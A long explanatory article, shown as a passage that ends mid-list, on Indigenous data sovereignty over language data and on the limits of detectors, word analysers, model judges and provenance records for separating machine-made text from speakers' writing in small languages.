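Some Indigenous developers are building tools that take these problems into account. Jared Coleman, a computer scientist and member of the Big Pine Paiute Tribe in California, organised the workshop that tested the Ojibwe chatbot, according to Loyola Marymount University. He has also worked with Paiute speakers and teachers on a translation tool.

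WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts* describes how Coleman gave a language model the Paiute words for "water", "drink" and "he", along with the phrase for "drink water". He then asked it for "he will drink water", and it translated the sentence correctly. When the tool can't translate something, it doesn't make up a translation, so a learner at least knows to ask a speaker.

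## Who should control a community's language and knowledge data?

Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their people, lands, languages and knowledge. Under this principle, Inuit would decide what happens to Inuktitut text, and Paiute speakers would decide what goes into a Paiute translation tool. In practice, Wikipedia leaves the decision to whoever edits it, and few laws give a community any say as a group. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has tried to change this by writing its own licence. The licence gives Te Hiku considerable control over people who sign up to use its tools, but much less over anyone else.

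### Where the principles come from

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, contains the broadest statement of communities' rights over their languages and knowledge. Article 31 recognizes Indigenous peoples' right to control and protect their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property in them. The article doesn't mention data, and the right to use and pass on languages is in Article 13. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, still read the declaration as supporting Indigenous control of Indigenous data.

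First Nations in Canada already had a more practical set of principles. In 1998 a committee overseeing a health survey drew up what became OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession. First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* explains the four terms:

- **Ownership:** a community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information.
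- **Control:** it has the right to seek control over all research and information management that affects it.
- **Access:** it must be able to get information about itself, wherever that is, and to decide who else can.
- **Possession:** it has physical control of the data, so it can assert and protect its ownership.

The committee added possession slightly later than the other three. Possession matters a lot for recordings and text, because a community that owns a recording in principle can do little with it if the only copy is on someone else's server.

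One of the cases behind OCAP was a 1990s diabetes study of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona. Scientists later used the study's blood samples to research schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, which members said they had never agreed to. People who recorded stories for their grandchildren could object for much the same reason if a developer trained a chatbot on the recordings.

OCAP applies only to First Nations, and each First Nation may interpret it differently. CARE, which stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics, is meant for Indigenous peoples everywhere. It began at a 2018 workshop in Botswana, where participants compared OCAP with Māori, Australian, Inuit and other frameworks.

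### How does CARE differ from FAIR?

Many researchers follow the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Roughly, that means giving a dataset a permanent identifier, clear terms of access, a standard format and a good description. These are all properties of the data, and a file of machine-generated Cree could have every one of them as long as its description gave its true origin.

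The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) criticises FAIR and similar principles for ignoring differences in power and history. CARE is about who the data affects and what people use it for. Carroll and colleagues want institutions to follow both CARE and FAIR. The two are mostly compatible, because data can be "accessible" under FAIR even if only people with permission can see it.

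CARE conflicts more with the idea that data should be "open by default", a principle of the Open Data Charter, which some governments follow. Carroll and colleagues found that the charter directly addressed only one part of CARE, collective benefit.

Communities also need to be able to find the data. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (Brown, West and colleagues, 2026) includes this as one of three requirements for Māori authority over research data, along with governance and lasting relationships with communities. A tribe can't decide what should happen to a box of tapes if the university's catalogue lists them only under a linguist's name.

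### What would CARE mean for the Inuktitut Wikipedia?

The Inuktitut Wikipedia is a useful test case for the CARE principles. MIT Technology Review found machine translation in most of its longer pages. Carroll and colleagues wrote the principles for research, government and institutional data, so applying them to a volunteer website takes some interpretation.

Some of the edition may not be Indigenous data. An article about an Inuit village clearly is, but a machine-translated article about volcanoes isn't about Inuit and no Inuk wrote it. The Māori scholar Karaitiana Taiuru defines Māori data more broadly, to include anything that may affect Māori (*Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, 2021). An equivalent Inuit definition would cover the volcano article, since readers could learn false Inuktitut from it.

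Collective benefit is the first of the four CARE principles. A page of nonsense doesn't benefit Inuit, although it adds to someone's article count and may end up in a company's training data. A readable machine translation is a harder case because it might help both Inuit readers and a company building a translation service to sell to the Nunavut government. CARE doesn't rule that out, but Inuit should get a fair share of any value from the data.

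Of the CARE principles, authority to control would most change how Wikipedia works. Currently, anyone can add an article, and editors discuss whether to delete it. Being Inuk or fluent in Inuktitut gives a person no formal authority. Under CARE, Inuit organisations could set the rules, such as requiring a speaker's approval before a machine translation is published.

Many Wikipedia editors would reasonably object to an outside organisation deciding what an encyclopedia can publish, especially in articles about that organisation. Inuit organisations could address most of this objection by approving only the quality of the Inuktitut and leaving the facts to editors.

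CARE's responsibility principle covers who should repair the damage. The person who pasted in the translation can't read it, so can't correct it. CARE also requires people who work with Indigenous data to support Indigenous data workers and help pay for new material in the language. This could apply to the Wikimedia Foundation and companies that train models on the edition. Correcting 250 articles at an hour each and 40 dollars an hour would cost 10,000 dollars, which would be easier to find than 250 hours of a fluent speaker's time.

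The last principle, ethics, makes Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing the main concern and judges harm from their point of view. If Inuit teachers find that an article misleads their students, a low deletion rate or a good automatic score does not override their judgment. Data should also come with a record of its origin, its purpose and any limits on consent, which would let developers exclude machine translations. CARE has no rule for settling disagreements among Inuit, for example when a teacher wants a clumsy article deleted but a reader finds it better than nothing.

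### Te Hiku Media and its licence

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 and represents five *iwi*, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) reports that Te Hiku had digitised thousands of hours of Māori recordings by 2017 but found transcribing them by hand slow and expensive, so it decided to build software that could recognise Māori speech.

The software needed recordings with matching text. *Power to the People?* (2022) reports that Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018. The resulting system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), Telkom University's reprint of an article from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

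Companies soon took an interest. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that a US translation company asked Māori speakers and academics for voice recordings. Te Hiku saw the request as an attempt to profit from Indigenous knowledge. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told ITU that "data is the new land". At a business forum in Melbourne in 2025, he said that if Māori don't control their own data, they will lose their identity as well as their language.

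The licence takes its name from *kaitiaki*, which means something like "guardian". Te Hiku has versions for different products, including the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* for a transcription tool. People who upload a recording remain its guardians and can share it within their organisation, but they may not use the tool to build Māori datasets or language models.

Another version covers the Papa Reo API, a service that lets other programs use Te Hiku's speech software. Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku may grant access to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, lists the forbidden uses:

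- surveillance and tracking
- building Māori corpora
- mining Māori data
- anything else inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty

A tribal radio station could therefore ask to use the service to transcribe its interviews, but couldn't use it to produce training data for a chatbot company.

The last item on the list is very broad, and Te Hiku calls the licence a living document that it will keep changing. Te Hiku can therefore respond to uses nobody has thought of yet, but even a well-meaning developer may not know in advance what is allowed, and might decide not to apply.

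Other organisations have taken up the licence. A New Zealand government innovation lab made it the default for cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), Te Hiku says it has a small team and prioritises requests from Indigenous communities and people who support their work on language revival.

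### How could Te Hiku enforce it?

Users of the Papa Reo API have to sign a legally binding agreement, so Te Hiku could sue anyone who broke it. Te Hiku could also stop providing the service, which is quicker and cheaper than going to court. Both options depend on Te Hiku keeping possession of the software and the recordings.

Te Hiku's position is much weaker against someone who never signed the licence. If a radio station puts a transcript on its website and a crawler copies it, Te Hiku has no contract with the company running the crawler. The station might have a copyright claim, but it would first have to show that the company used the transcript, and the company may be in another country. No court seems to have published a ruling on the licence, so nobody knows how a judge would interpret its broader terms.

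Disability organisations have the same worries about licences for their own data. In *Terms of Care* (2026), participants raised problems with enforcement, monitoring and data that crosses borders. The study still recommends licences as one tool among several, because a community can write a licence without a large organisation or much legal help.

Keeping data on a community's own computers avoids some of these problems. *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* (Mathieson, 2026) describes a storage network for Māori organisations that is independent of government systems. Such a network can protect private recordings, but not public web pages.

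### The conflict with Wikipedia's licence

Wikipedia publishes its text under a Creative Commons licence, a standard set of terms for free reuse. Anyone may copy, change or sell the text if they credit the source and release any adapted version on the same terms. They don't have to ask the writer or the writer's community, and the writer can't later withdraw permission.

A writer therefore can't put text on Wikipedia and also keep it under a licence like Te Hiku's. Taiuru's adapted versions are more permissive, letting people share data freely with the licence attached, but they are also incompatible with Wikipedia because they don't allow commercial use.

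An outsider can add a machine translation of an English article because the English text is already under the right licence. Rather perversely, an elder who wants to replace that translation with a good account of the same subject has to let any company reuse the account.

Supporters of open licences can fairly reply that nobody has to put a sacred story on Wikipedia, and that free reuse has benefits. A Māori school can print an article without paying or asking permission, and a volunteer can correct it without finding the author.

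Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer, thinks the benefits of open language data mostly go to people who are already well off. A large company can do more with 300 hours of free speech recordings than most tribes can. In *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), he compares adding Indigenous recordings to Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of recorded speech, with putting Indigenous artefacts in museums in the 18th century. He also mentions national parks, which governments created for the "public good" on land taken from Indigenous people.

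Mager and colleagues take a middle position. The speakers they asked generally felt that the community should have access to its data and to research results, and the researchers note that some documentation projects have denied access even to the speakers. But they doubt that Creative Commons is the best choice, since it was not designed for Indigenous needs.

### Does withholding good text make the problem worse?

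If speakers keep their best writing off the public web, models will learn from whatever is left. Suppose a language has 1,000 public pages, half of them bad, and a community archive has 3,000 good unpublished pages. Publishing them would cut the share of bad pages from 50% to 12.5%. Learners will probably use chatbots whatever the archive decides, so publishing might get them better answers.

Jones acknowledged at the Melbourne forum that speakers of small languages are excluded from voice technology, which marginalises the languages further. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) describes the same tension between sovereignty over language data and technology that could help revive a language.

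One reply is that the archive cannot undo publication, while outsiders will keep adding bad text. If they add 500 bad pages a year in the example, half the pages will be bad again after six years. If the archive had published nothing, seven-eighths would be bad, which is much worse, but the archive would have given up control for a benefit that shrinks every year.

Publishing good text doesn't guarantee a good model either. ALTLab already had a Plains Cree dictionary online when ChatGPT produced its false Cree. A dictionary is much less than a model needs, and OpenAI may not have used it. Even so, a small community can't make a company use its material well.

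Better models also wouldn't satisfy everyone. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, ChatGPT and Claude now write fluent Māori, after companies collected text and audio from Māori communities without permission. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, objects that Māori had no say in this and don't own what the models produce. He particularly values the dialects, but the models write the standard Māori used in schools and on national television.

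*Power to the People?* reports a related Māori argument that sharing data lets companies with no connection to the language shape its future. At a summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig warned against giving data to companies that "don't care about us" (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

A community can withhold text from companies without withholding it from speakers. Te Hiku offers a pronunciation app. Keegan and a student, Kingsley Eng, have built a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from under eight hours of recordings. In a test, 68 fluent speakers told it apart from the real speaker only 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

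Mahelona, who is Native Hawaiian, recommends the same approach in Hawaiʻi. He argued in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Native Hawaiians developing sovereign AI data* (2025) that data sovereignty starts with Native Hawaiians building AI for themselves. He again argued for community-led language technology in September 2026, as a guest on the podcast episode *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism*.

This is a good answer for Māori, but less so for smaller languages. Papa Reo is a seven-year project with government funding, while a community whose language has 200 elderly speakers is unlikely to have any engineers. Te Hiku wants Papa Reo to help such communities build their own tools, but until it does, their young people will use ChatGPT.

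The dilemma is also less severe for some kinds of text than for others. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* cites research on Indigenous communities that have asked outsiders not to digitise their language and culture. Many other communities could publish school essays, weather reports and council minutes while holding back ceremonies and family histories. A model can learn the word for "lava" without being trained on a sacred story. Companies would still get the everyday text for free, and someone would have to separate it from the rest, but this seems the best compromise for a community that wants better models.

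No one seems to have measured how much withholding text has harmed any model. Most of the small-language text that companies lack was probably never digital, so communities' decisions to withhold text may explain only a small part of the shortage.

### Who speaks for the community?

These principles all assume that a community can make a decision, but members of a community can disagree. The people Mager and colleagues questioned disagreed about releasing an experimental translation system, and Cherokee respondents disagreed about using AI in teaching.

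Taiuru points out that no single body represents all Māori. Each iwi is autonomous, and most don't elect their representatives. He proposes separate licences for iwi, *hapū* (smaller kinship groups), *marae* (communal meeting places), families and Māori organisations. He expects people to talk less about "Māori data" and more about the data of a particular group.

That puts decisions closer to the people affected, but it can also require more people to agree. Keegan's synthetic voice is based on one woman, Ngaringi Katipa, who belongs to three iwi. Under ordinary intellectual property law, the voice is hers. Keegan says that in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, so he is discussing its guardianship with all three iwi instead of releasing it publicly. Following the same process for a Wikipedia article with twenty authors from different places could take longer than writing the article.

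Individuals can lose out too. Under the Māori data principles that Taiuru adapts, collective rights sometimes override an individual's. That makes sense for a family's genealogy, because one cousin can't publish it without revealing information about the others. It's harder to justify when a young poet wants to put her own work online and her elders disapprove.

Some languages have no obvious body to consult. No council represents all Fulfulde speakers, for example. The active Wikipedia editors may then be the closest to a representative group, although few people chose them. Wikimedia's language committee, not a Greenlandic authority, approved the closure of the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

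### What force do the principles have?

CARE and OCAP aren't laws. The First Nations Information Governance Centre states that no Western law recognises a community's rights in its information, which is largely why First Nations created OCAP. First Nations can still give OCAP local force by passing their own privacy laws and signing data-sharing agreements, and dozens of communities have applied it.

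The UN declaration isn't directly enforceable either, as the Te Kotahi Research Institute's *TKRI IP Guidelines* (2024) explain. A 2021 Canadian law commits the federal government to bringing its laws into line with the declaration, but it doesn't place that duty on Wikipedia or chatbot companies.

New Zealand law recognises the Māori language as a *taonga*, or treasure. But Kukutai wrote in 2024 that the country had no Māori data sovereignty law and that its Privacy Act didn't recognise collective privacy. She thought Māori communities might be the best defence against misuse. Traditional Knowledge Labels, digital tags that state a community's conditions for using an item, aren't legally enforceable.

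New Zealand's Parliament passed the Haka Ka Mate Attribution Act 2014 to protect a single work, Ka Mate, the *haka* that the national rugby team performs. The act gives the tribe Ngāti Toa a right to have the work's composer credited. Lai, Pirini and Teniteni-Smeaton (2025), in *A Review of the Law and Governance around Haka Ka Mate*, conclude that the tribe's guardianship needs better protection than the act provides. Protecting a whole language by passing a separate act for each work would be impractical in any case.

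*Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* describes Colombia's Law 1381 as recognising Indigenous communities' right to control their intellectual property, including language data. Australian law protects some aspects of Indigenous cultural and intellectual property but doesn't recognise it as a legal right, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists' Control* (2026). An Australian parliamentary committee on AI and copyright was due to report on 30 November 2026.

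There is little sign that CARE binds any large AI company. The early adopters that Carroll and colleagues name are a research network, the Smithsonian Institution and the Open Data Charter. Before opening its digital collections, the Smithsonian issued a directive identifying culturally sensitive material as needing extra care.

A website owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, and some AI companies say they respect it. But the file covers only that site. If someone has copied a tribe's stories onto another website, the tribe has to persuade that site's owner to add the same request.

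## How can machine text be told from a speaker's text?

For most small languages, no software can reliably tell machine text from a speaker's text by the words alone. Detectors can work well when trained on the right language and the right kind of machine text, but few small languages have such a detector, and those made for English can give misleading results. A fluent speaker can tell whether a text is good, but not always whether a person or a machine wrote it. The surest method is to record a text's origin when someone adds it to a collection, though that record is easily lost when the text is copied.

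### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because machine text tends to be less surprising than a person's writing. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives each word. An unusual subject also makes a text surprising, whoever wrote it, so a detector called Binoculars uses a second, similar model for comparison:

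score = first model's average surprise at the text / first model's average surprise at the second model's predictions

Suppose the bottom figure is 2.5 for a passage. If the average surprise at the actual words is 2.0, the score is 0.8, which suggests a machine wrote it. If the writer chose less predictable words and the average is 2.6, the score is 1.04, which suggests a person wrote it.

Predictability can help identify machine text only if the models were trained on enough of the language. A model trained on hardly any Inuktitut will assign a low probability to almost every word, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Human text can also be mistaken for machine text. Ozaman points out in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) that the models may have been trained on the human texts, which makes those texts more predictable and so more machine-like. Where the Bible and Wikipedia make up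 most of what exists online in a language, this could affect much of the good text.

Developers train other detectors on examples of text known to be written by people and text known to be written by machines. These detectors may learn differences that hold only for the languages, subjects and machines in the examples. They also need a lot of labelled text, which small languages usually lack.

### What a 15% detection rate means

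For their estimate of AI-written web pages, Visokay and colleagues tested five detectors on texts in several languages other than English, including Chinese, German, Russian and Italian. One version of Binoculars caught 15.1% of the machine texts. The other four detectors caught between 0.5% and 70.8%, and the best was Pangram 4, a commercial product. Most of the languages were large and the machine texts came from models of around 2023, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well detectors would work on a small language today.

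Suppose 400 of the 1,000 articles in a Wikipedia edition are machine-generated, and a detector flags 15% of machine-generated articles and 5% of human-written ones. It would flag 60 machine-generated articles and miss 340. It would also flag 30 of the 600 human-written articles, a third of the 90 flagged in total. If editors deleted all 90, the machine-generated share would fall only from 40% to 37%.

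The 5% is a reasonable assumption. Visokay and colleagues set the four free detectors to flag about 1% of human test texts. On real English-only pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI writing, their main detector flagged 4.5%. On pages that combined English with another language, it flagged 28.5%. The errors were concentrated on certain websites, which suggests that page layouts were triggering the detector. Pages in small languages often include some English, so their error rates could also be high.

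A weak detector can still help to estimate how much of a collection is machine-made, even if it can't identify the individual texts:

machine-made share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (0.09 − 0.05) / (0.15 − 0.05), or 40%, which is correct. But the answer depends heavily on the error rates used. Assuming a false-positive rate of 3% instead of 5% would give 50%, and assuming 7% would give 25%. For most small languages, nobody has measured either error rate. Visokay and colleagues use a much more elaborate correction of this kind.

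### Tests in Kazakh, Swahili and Afrikaans

Kazakh has millions of speakers and its own language models, so it is better placed than most low-resource languages. Ozaman collected 3,811 passages that were online before ChatGPT's release, taken from encyclopedia articles, news, other web pages and student work. It also collected more than 5,000 passages that models had written, translated or altered. Five public detectors trained on English did badly on this collection. The last row of the table shows a detector that Ozaman trained on Kazakh.

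| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| TMR | 81.4% | 52.2% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| HC3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained on Kazakh | 0.8% | 98.8% |

TMR was more likely to flag a person's writing than a machine's. HC3 flagged nothing, whether written by a person or a machine. When Ozaman adjusted the five English-trained detectors to flag about 1% of human passages, none flagged more than 1.3% of the machine-generated passages.

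The Kazakh-trained detector shows how much suitable training helps, and results in other languages agree. Ammar, Hadi and Butt (2025), in *AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, trained a detector on Urdu text, and it reached 91% accuracy. *DetectRL-X* (2026) found that detectors tested on the kind of text they were trained on did about equally well in languages with simple and complex grammar, so complex grammar doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In all these tests, though, the machine text resembled the training examples, and machine text in real records may not.

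The Kazakh detector did much worse on unfamiliar text. It caught only 47% and 63% of the passages from two models adapted to Kazakh whose output wasn't in its training data. Kazakhstan is moving from the Cyrillic alphabet to a Latin one, and when Ozaman converted the machine passages to Latin letters, the detector caught none of them. Converting them back to Cyrillic before the check raised the detection rate to 99%. A detector for Inuktitut, which also has two scripts, would need the same conversion step.

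The detector was also less reliable on short texts. At its original setting, it wrongly flagged 24% of 50-word excerpts written by people, compared with 8% of full passages. Machine passages in the training data tended to be shorter than human ones, so the detector probably learned to associate shortness with machine text. Adjusting the setting cut the false alarm rate on excerpts to 1%, but the detector then missed a third of the machine-written excerpts. This is a serious limitation for small Wikipedia editions, such as the Fulfulde one, where half of the articles are even shorter than these excerpts.

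The detector flagged only 7.9% of passages that software had translated from Russian, the most worrying result for small-language records. It was trained on text that models generated from scratch, while a translation keeps much of the content and order of a person's original. A detector that works well on AI writing may therefore miss most of the unreviewed translations on a small Wikipedia.

Detecting machine translations is a separate task. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, gave three language models texts in Swahili and Afrikaans and asked whether a person or a machine had translated each one. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 identified between 14% and 46% of the machine translations. On one set of Swahili sentences, GPT-5 labelled 14% of the machine translations and 25% of the human ones as machine-made, which is slightly worse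 than guessing. Giving the models six labelled examples didn't reliably help. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Programs trained for the task did better, especially on longer passages. One of them scored 67% on single Afrikaans sentences, where guessing would score 50%, and 97% on passages of typically two to five sentences. In Swahili, its score rose only from 66% on sentences to 73% on passages. These tests used the same four translation systems as the training data. In English and Spanish, Yemanberhan and colleagues could also test translations from unfamiliar systems, and the programs caught fewer of them. On passages of English legal text, for example, the share caught fell from 94% to 85%.

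Better translations are also harder to detect. The three language models detected about 46% of the worst translations and 16% of the best. This matters less to readers, who are harmed mainly by bad translations, than to anyone collecting examples of how speakers write.

*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) notes that machine translations keep recognisable traces after a person has edited them. A detector could therefore correctly flag a text as machine-generated even though a speaker has reviewed and corrected it.

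Wrongly flagging a text as machine-generated can damage its writer's reputation. Visokay and colleagues write that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's writer denies using AI. Ozaman advises treating a flag as a reason to talk to the writer, never as proof.

### Clues outside the text

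Some methods rely on the circumstances in which machine text usually appears. Thompson and colleagues grouped web sentences that are translations of each other, and they suggest filtering sentences by group size. For example, a developer might drop any Swahili sentence that has matches in seven other languages. Such a filter would remove much of the text that website owners translate in bulk for advertising.

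This filter would miss an English Wikipedia article translated only into Inuktitut, and anything a chatbot had made up, since that has no original to match. It would also remove carefully translated Bible verses, which could be some of the best sentences available in a language where churches produced much of the writing. Because the filter can't distinguish an original from its translations, it might remove a Swahili writer's own text if the writer's website offered automatic translations into ten languages.

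Translation plug-ins often leave traces in a page's code, such as the plug-in's name. The rules that Paracrawl's builders used against common plug-ins take little computation and need no knowledge of the language. But they have to run before anyone extracts the text, because most corpora don't keep the code. They can't find a translation that someone pasted in by hand, and they may remove a page where the owner paid a speaker to correct the plug-in's output. Neither plug-in rules nor translation groups check vocabulary, so they don't directly penalise dialect or new words.

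Wikipedia offers much more information, since it records who edited each page and when. Alshahrani and colleagues used this information to build a detector for template-translated articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition. For each article they collected the number of edits, editors, bytes, characters and words. They used rules about creation dates, edit counts and types of accounts to label articles as written before or after the mass translation began, and picked 10,000 of each. They trained several programs on 80% of these articles and tested them on the rest. The best program, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, classified every test article correctly.

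That perfect score is partly circular. The number of edits helped decide the labels and was also one of the program's inputs, so the program could largely reproduce the researchers' own rules. The number of editors alone was enough for a perfect score. Versions of XGBoost that used only the words of the articles provide better evidence, and they were still right more than 98% of the time. Even there, the older and newer articles may have differed in subject as well as in who wrote them.

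The rules also left about 570,000 of the 736,000 articles unlabelled because they fitted neither group. Those are probably the harder cases, and the accuracy figures don't cover them. The researchers have put the detector online, and it may well be useful for finding more articles of the same kind, but using it on another edition would be risky. In a very small Wikipedia, a good article by the only active speaker may also have one editor and few edits. A version that relies on words could mistake a dialect or recent vocabulary for machine text if the human examples contained little of either.

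### Dictionaries and word analysers

False Cree and false Ojibwe contain many words that don't exist, so an obvious approach is to look the words up in a dictionary. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) describes using word lists, among other filters, to clean web text in more than 1,500 languages. Text with too few known words is probably in the wrong language or badly garbled.

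A list can't hold every word of a language like Inuktitut, where speakers build new ones all the time. A word analyser instead stores word parts, with rules for their order and how they change when joined. It would accept *umiqanngittuq* ("he doesn't have a beard") but reject *umikqanngittuq*, because *umik* should have lost its *k*. An analyser for Plains Cree should also reject *nimîcisow*, the "I eats" form in the fraudulent word book.

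But neither a dictionary nor an analyser can catch a real word given the wrong meaning, such as *amisk* ("beaver"), which the book gives as "time". Most of the entries Antti Arppe judged entirely wrong were of this kind.

Impossible words may also become less common in machine text, because developers can use analysers too. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* cites a system that checked Bashkir nouns as a language model translated. The model's translation score rose from 16 to 26 out of 100. If such systems spread, more bad translations will consist entirely of valid words.

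The bigger danger is rejecting good text. A later version of the Bashkir analyser recognised 174 of 250 test forms, so if all 250 were genuine, it rejected about three in ten correct nouns. The Inuktitut program that Roest tested returned no result for about one word in nine, so it might fail on ten words in a good 90-word article. An archive should therefore compare a text's share of unrecognised words with the share in writing it trusts, rather than count every unrecognised word as an error.

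Checking words against a list would wrongly flag some writers more than others. A list based on the Asante dialect of Twi would flag Akuapem spellings, and a strict Yorùbá checker would flag text by the many fluent speakers who leave out accents and underdots. Such checks would also flag new software terms, borrowed words, family names and words invented by poets. An archive can reduce the problem by showing speakers the rejected words and adding the genuine ones to the list. This takes time, but it also improves the dictionary.

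### Can another model judge the text?

A developer who can't find speakers may ask a language model to rate the text, or use a program that compares the text's meaning with that of an English original. These scores often differ from speakers' ratings, as two recent studies illustrate.

For *The Invisible Gap*, four models translated 142 English questions and answers into Hindi, Telugu and Kannada written in Latin letters. One automatic score compared the meaning of each answer with the English. Some of the supposed Telugu answers from Qwen, a Chinese model, were the English text unchanged, and these scored a perfect 1.0. Its genuine Telugu answers averaged 0.67. A filter that kept the highest-scoring answers would therefore have selected the untranslated English over the Telugu.

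Claude Opus 4.8 also rated answers, and its scores differed from the speakers' by about 4 points out of 12 on average. It gave one answer 10.4, while the speaker gave it 3. The size of the gap calls for some caution because only one speaker per language took part, and many of the 72 answers they rated were chosen because something had gone wrong. But the problem with copied English doesn't depend on the speakers' opinions.

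In the Bashkir study, which had more raters, three speakers and three language models scored 100 machine-written texts from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and correctness of the Bashkir. The speakers agreed with each other fairly well. The correlation between their scores and the models' was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correctness, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for correctness was too weak to rule out chance.

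The models used as judges rated the Bashkir of GPT-2, an early and mostly English model, slightly above that of YandexGPT, a recent Russian model, by 2.66 to 2.56. Speakers gave GPT-2 2.33 and YandexGPT 3.82. The judges were open models that the researchers could run themselves. A stronger model might do better, but a developer would need ratings from speakers to find out.

Speakers can also be wrong about who wrote a text. Ozaman cites a test in which people compared 300 pairs of Kazakh texts, one from GPT-4o and one from Wikipedia, and were right about 80% of the time, which is far better than guessing. A speaker's opinion is therefore stronger evidence about whether a text makes sense than about who wrote it.

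### Recording where a text came from

Provenance is a record of who made a text, from what source, with what tools and with whose permission. With this record, readers don't have to guess from style whether a text came from a speaker or a machine. Several kinds of provenance record are already in use.

| Record | What it contains | Who applies it | How copying loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Translation tag | That an edit came from the tool, and whether much of the machine text was unmodified | Wikipedia's software | A text-only copy leaves out the page history |
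| Dated snapshot | That a text existed by a certain date | A web archive, library or project such as Common Crawl | Someone republishes the text without the date |
| Dataset documentation | Sources, dates, filters, permissions and known faults | The dataset's builder | Another builder merges the data and drops the notes |
| Content Credentials | Signed details of a file's origin and edits | The creator's software, device or publisher | A website strips the details, or someone copies only the words |
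| Traditional Knowledge Labels | A community's conditions and explanations | The community, often with an archive | A crawler takes the text but not the label |

Wikipedia's developers learned that a record of machine translation should be hard to remove. They first put translations containing a lot of unmodified machine text into a maintenance category, which editors could remove after improving the page. According to a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator, nobody could then track those articles. An edit tag, by contrast, stays in the page's history, and editors can search recent changes for it.

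The tag's accuracy depends on the measurement behind it. Another Wikimedia Phabricator ticket lists problems that developers wanted to address, including how to count reordered words and how to measure changes in languages written without spaces. A label's wording can also mislead. While working on the tool's messages, one developer on Wikimedia Phabricator worried that people would take "unreviewed content" to mean that nobody had checked the facts. "No fluent speaker has checked this translation" would be longer but clearer.

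Dated snapshots are useful because nobody can backdate a page in an independent archive. If a library's copy of a Kazakh article is from May 2022, ChatGPT didn't write it, though that doesn't mean a person did. Ozaman, a native speaker, checked 52 supposedly human passages from before ChatGPT and judged only 33 to be sound. Twelve were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translations.

ChatGPT's release is the wrong cut-off date for many languages. Free machine translation has been online since 1997, according to Thompson and colleagues, and template bots also came well before chatbots. A safer cut-off would be the date a translation service first added the language. For a language no service has covered, ChatGPT's release may still be a sensible choice, as long as bots and non-speakers weren't already producing text in it.

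Dataset documentation can carry much more detail. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a standard set of questions about why someone made a dataset, how they collected it and what it should not be used for. *GlotCC* (2024), a web corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, comes with the results of a self-audit and advice that users check that it suits their purpose. A general warning doesn't identify bad sentences, though. If the builder stores the web address, date and translation status next to each sentence, that information is more likely to survive a merger with other datasets.

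Content Credentials come from a coalition of technology and media companies. They use a digital signature, so a reader's software can detect whether anyone has changed the file or its record since it was signed. They can't prove that the signer was honest or that the Cree is correct. They are best suited to images, recordings and finished documents. Copying a paragraph from a signed document into a web page usually doesn't copy the credentials, so a text without them could still be genuine.

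Traditional Knowledge Labels come from Local Contexts, an organisation that helps Indigenous communities manage their cultural material. A community picks the labels and can write its own explanation for each. It can use them to ask for attribution, restrict use to a certain season, or state that it has verified how an item is presented. A verification label is probably the closest of these records to a statement that speakers endorse a text. It doesn't automatically show whether a machine helped to write the text, so the community would have to add that to the explanation.

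### What a small archive can do

Suppose an archive has 5,000 texts in its language and can pay a fluent speaker for 40 hours. At ten minutes a text, the speaker can read 240 of them, or about 5%. The following order would make good use of that time.

1. Ask everyone who contributes a new text who wrote it, whether they used translation software or a language model, and which speaker checked it. Keep the answers next to the text itself, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. This costs almost nothing and prevents the problem from growing.

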